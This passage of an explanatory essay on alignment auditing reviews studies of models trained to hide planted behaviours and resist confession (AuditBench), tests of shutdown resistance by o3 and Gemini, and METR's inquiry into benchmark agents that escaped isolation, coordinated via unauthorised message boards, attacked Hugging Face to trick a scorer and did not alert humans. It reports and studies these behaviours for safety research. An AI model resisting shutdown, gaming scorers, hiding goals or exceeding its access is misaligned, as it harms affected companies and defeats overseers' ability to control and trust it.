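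Four teams are too few to show how well auditing works. If each team had only an even chance of succeeding, at least three would still succeed 31% of the time. The same people also can't repeat the audit once they know the planted goal.

A model that has learned to withhold information in its replies may still reveal it in other kinds of text. Marks and colleagues therefore had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue a text outside any conversation. A single odd output is only a clue, so the auditor still has to guess what general tendency produced it and test that guess on new prompts.

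### Agents as auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that plays the same game, so researchers can run it repeatedly. The agent can chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

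Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The pooled agents therefore did only about as well as four independent agents would if somebody could recognise the right answer among theirs. The pooled agents may have shared the same early ideas, or some of their wrong answers may have been convincing.

In one example, a clue in the model's internals led the agent to the general hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested this hypothesis and confirmed it. But this habit is only a disposition, and the agent would still have to find out what goal, if any, explains it.

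Anthropic also built an agent that starts from a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The 88% and the 13% come from tasks too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that testing a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of one.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

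One model with one planted goal is a narrow basis for judging auditing methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many replies, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues. They then trained every model not to confess, either with a milder method that only showed it discreet replies or with a tougher one that also penalized confessions.

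An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished by listing ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if a second model judged that any of them captured the hidden behaviour.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
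| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than chat. In two thirds of the attempts where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from conversations and received the tougher training, and on those models no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

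This may explain a disagreement about interpretability. Anthropic found interpretability tools and a search of the training data essential to winning Marks and colleagues' game, whereas in AuditBench the best tools needed only the model's outputs. Tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse on average than chat alone on the models given the tougher training.

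The success rates also somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do in a real audit, where nobody could tell which of ten guesses was right, or whether any was. And many of the 14 behaviours are dispositions rather than goals. An agent that notices a model becoming more excitable over a conversation has found the planted behaviour, but not necessarily an outcome that the model pursues.

### From a clue to a hypothesis

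Two cases from AuditBench show how information about single outputs can lead to a general claim.

| Step | A model biased against AI regulation | A model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clue from particular texts | Internal features for AI governance and criticism of government are active | The model writes user messages whose authors say they work for Anthropic |
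| General hypothesis | It has a slanted view of AI policy | It treats Anthropic staff differently |
| Test on new prompts | Ask for its views on AI policy | Write to it as users from different AI companies |

In the first case, a sparse autoencoder supplied the internal features. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Several other tools worked better, so the autoencoder was helpful but not essential. In the second case, the agent rarely identified the favouritism with chat alone. When it could read user messages written by the model, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted the favouritism.

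The two clues were useful because they led the agent to a comparison it probably would not have tried otherwise. Neither fully explains an output, since a list of active internal features doesn't show how the model used them, and an invented message from an Anthropic employee doesn't show how the model would reply to one.

The agent often had a good clue but didn't make good use of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed internal features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the agent read summaries that directly described a model's rising enthusiasm and mistook that enthusiasm for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports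 a hypothesis, but hard to come up with the right one from so many possibilities.

Some tools also produced false evidence. When the researchers changed models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to misconduct they had no tendency towards, and the agent wasted time on these confessions. An auditor who treated each confession as an explanation of the model's behaviour would have inferred goals that the model didn't have.

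### Are planted goals easier to find?

A planted behaviour may leave traces that a goal acquired in ordinary training wouldn't. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow additional training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A goal that emerged gradually from many kinds of training might be spread more widely. The way behaviours were planted also seems to have helped the most successful tools in AuditBench. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, where it revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts, probably because it prompted them to reproduce their training material.

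The agent also had an unrealistic advantage because it was instructed to look for a planted behaviour. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

On the other hand, the researchers trained these models not to confess. A goal that arises by accident might be easier to find if nothing in training had taught the model to hide it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also well behind the strongest current models, which might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their models best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for estimating how often an audit would find a real hidden goal.

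*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test of Anthropic's pre-release audits, using models that made no effort to hide their aims. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The result is encouraging for detecting open sabotage, but two harmless models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

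### How much one act should change our minds

For an ordinary model, nobody can look up the right answer, so an auditor has to judge how strongly the evidence supports a goal. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the model has the goal / probability if it doesn't).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the lending model pursues fee income wherever nobody checks. The model then raises a customer's fee on an unreviewed file. Fees rise for many reasons, so this might be only twice as likely if the model has the goal as if it doesn't, and the probability would rise to about 2%. But suppose a local explanation shows that the model raised the fee because no supervisor would review the file. If that is ten times as likely with the goal as without it, the odds become 10 to 99, a probability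 of about 9%.

Further acts multiply the odds by ten each time, as long as they are independent.

| Independent acts, each ten times likelier under the goal | Odds | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 99 | 99.9% |

Several raised fees may be no stronger evidence of the goal than one if they share a cause. Suppose the bank's software has a fault that, on one day in ten, gives the model the wrong fee schedule for every unreviewed file. A model with the goal raises the fees on these files every day, while a model without it raises them only on faulty days. One raised fee is therefore ten times as likely if the model has the goal. Five raised fees on the same day are also only ten times as likely, because a single fault would produce all five. The probability that the model has the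 goal stays at 9%, even though the local explanation of each decision is correct. If the five decisions came from different days with independent faults, the probability would be 99.9%.

The calculation also depends on which alternative explanations the auditor considers. If two explanations predict the same acts equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing more of those acts won't help the auditor choose between them. The auditor needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

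### Did the models want to survive?

A 2025 dispute about shutdown shows how researchers can distinguish between two explanations of a model's behaviour by changing its situation. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through maths problems when they received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

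One explanation is that these models value their own survival. Another is that they were trying to finish the maths and didn't know which instruction took priority. In July 2025, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these explanations with their own version of the experiment. They counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately, without looking around first. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five variants.

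| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions to solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Added instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clearer instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No added instruction, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

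The first version produced about 930 failures to comply, but these barely help to distinguish a wish to survive from an attempt to finish the maths, because we would expect them under either explanation. The last three versions are much more informative. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted when it learned that it would be wiped, and should have kept resisting once the maths was finished. This model did neither, as we would expect if it was trying to complete its task.

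The researchers had formed this hypothesis by reading what the model wrote just after the shutdown message. In the second version, whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. Each statement explained a single episode. By changing the instructions, the researchers tested whether the explanation held generally. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs of each.

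The results don't rule out a weak preference for survival. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3%, and that bound applies only to that wording. The model also suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes in the first version and 89% in the second. If it recognised the later versions as artificial too, its compliance there is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real threat.

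Small changes in wording also mattered. When Palisade tried clearer instructions, resistance fell but did not disappear, and the Google DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording was less effective than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that the strength, clarity and position of the instruction all affected compliance. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

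Palisade agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete tasks, and said it had never claimed otherwise. The two sides still disagreed about how reassuring this is. Some critics argued that it is hardly reassuring, because staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable system could resist shutdown repeatedly without valuing survival for its own sake. The Google DeepMind team's side replied that a prompt can restrict a goal that comes from the prompt, but not one that the model brings to every situation.

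The disposition is dangerous whatever its source, as the critics say, but the source affects what we should predict. If the model resists only to finish an assigned task, a clear instruction should stop it, as happened here. If survival is itself one of the model's goals, the instruction may work in one setting and fail in another.

### The motive behind the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

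METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents that broke in seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. An earlier account said that they had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident after that account, working at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

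The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 showed both. When the AI systems had to pick one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says that the two motives were often hard to separate, and that an agent might want records of other attempts for reasons other than finding a solution.

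The agents' circumstances support METR's conclusion better than these counts do. The benchmark authors estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be hacked in the way the instructions require, and many agents were already confident that their task was impossible. They had also worked out how to produce the answer for any task, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Information about the scorer would be obviously useful to an agent in this position, which would have little use for a stolen solution to an impossible task.

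Other behaviour complicates the idea that each agent simply wanted a high score for itself. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, and METR saw no sign that agents exploited each other's work without contributing. But some of these risk-takers reasoned that their own chances of success were already close to zero, so they had little to lose. Another agent called off a similar experiment because the risk to its own result seemed too great. The agents may have been pursuing scores, helping those they called "peers", or following requests as training had taught them to. A researcher told METR that training had encouraged agents to cooperate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover whether this explains their behaviour.

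METR also looked for evidence that the agents wanted to deceive people. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, but ethical doubts seldom changed what they did. The search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. These findings fit a narrow focus on the scorer better than a plan against the people running the test.

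### What METR could not test

METR couldn't run the kind of experiment that helped settle the shutdown question, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. METR therefore couldn't test whether the model would still try to break in if it had a solvable task, had no message board, or was told plainly that the scorer would ignore its methods.

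The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The same model accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents involved. METR found that it made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification of the 100 agents' motives in detail. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully explain why they acted as they did.

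OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The agreement excluded three questions that matter a great deal for inferring a goal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Commenters on LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared, criticized these limits and the use of a participating model as an analyst. One argued that the high share of impossible tasks was an important cause of the behaviour.

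Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the research model seeks high scores by any available means, whatever the task. If joining the attack is ten times likelier under that hypothesis, one agent's decision to join raises the probability to 9%. Multiplying the odds by ten again for each of the other 700 or so agents would be a mistake, because they all worked on the same benchmark, read the same messages and held the same mistaken belief about the scorer. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. That is strong evidence of how the model behaves in this situation, but the 700 decisions may be little better than one as evidence of a goal the model would pursue elsewhere.

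The sample also leaves out agents that could have provided a comparison. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, but nearly all the transcripts came from those that had used the message board. An auditor would want to know what agents with the same impossible tasks did when they never found the board.

Evidence from other settings would add much more than another hundred transcripts from that hour. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create and use unauthorized message boards since at least May 2026. If the models did this on unrelated tasks, without impossible goals or encouragement from other agents, it would be harder to attribute the behavior to the benchmark. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers.
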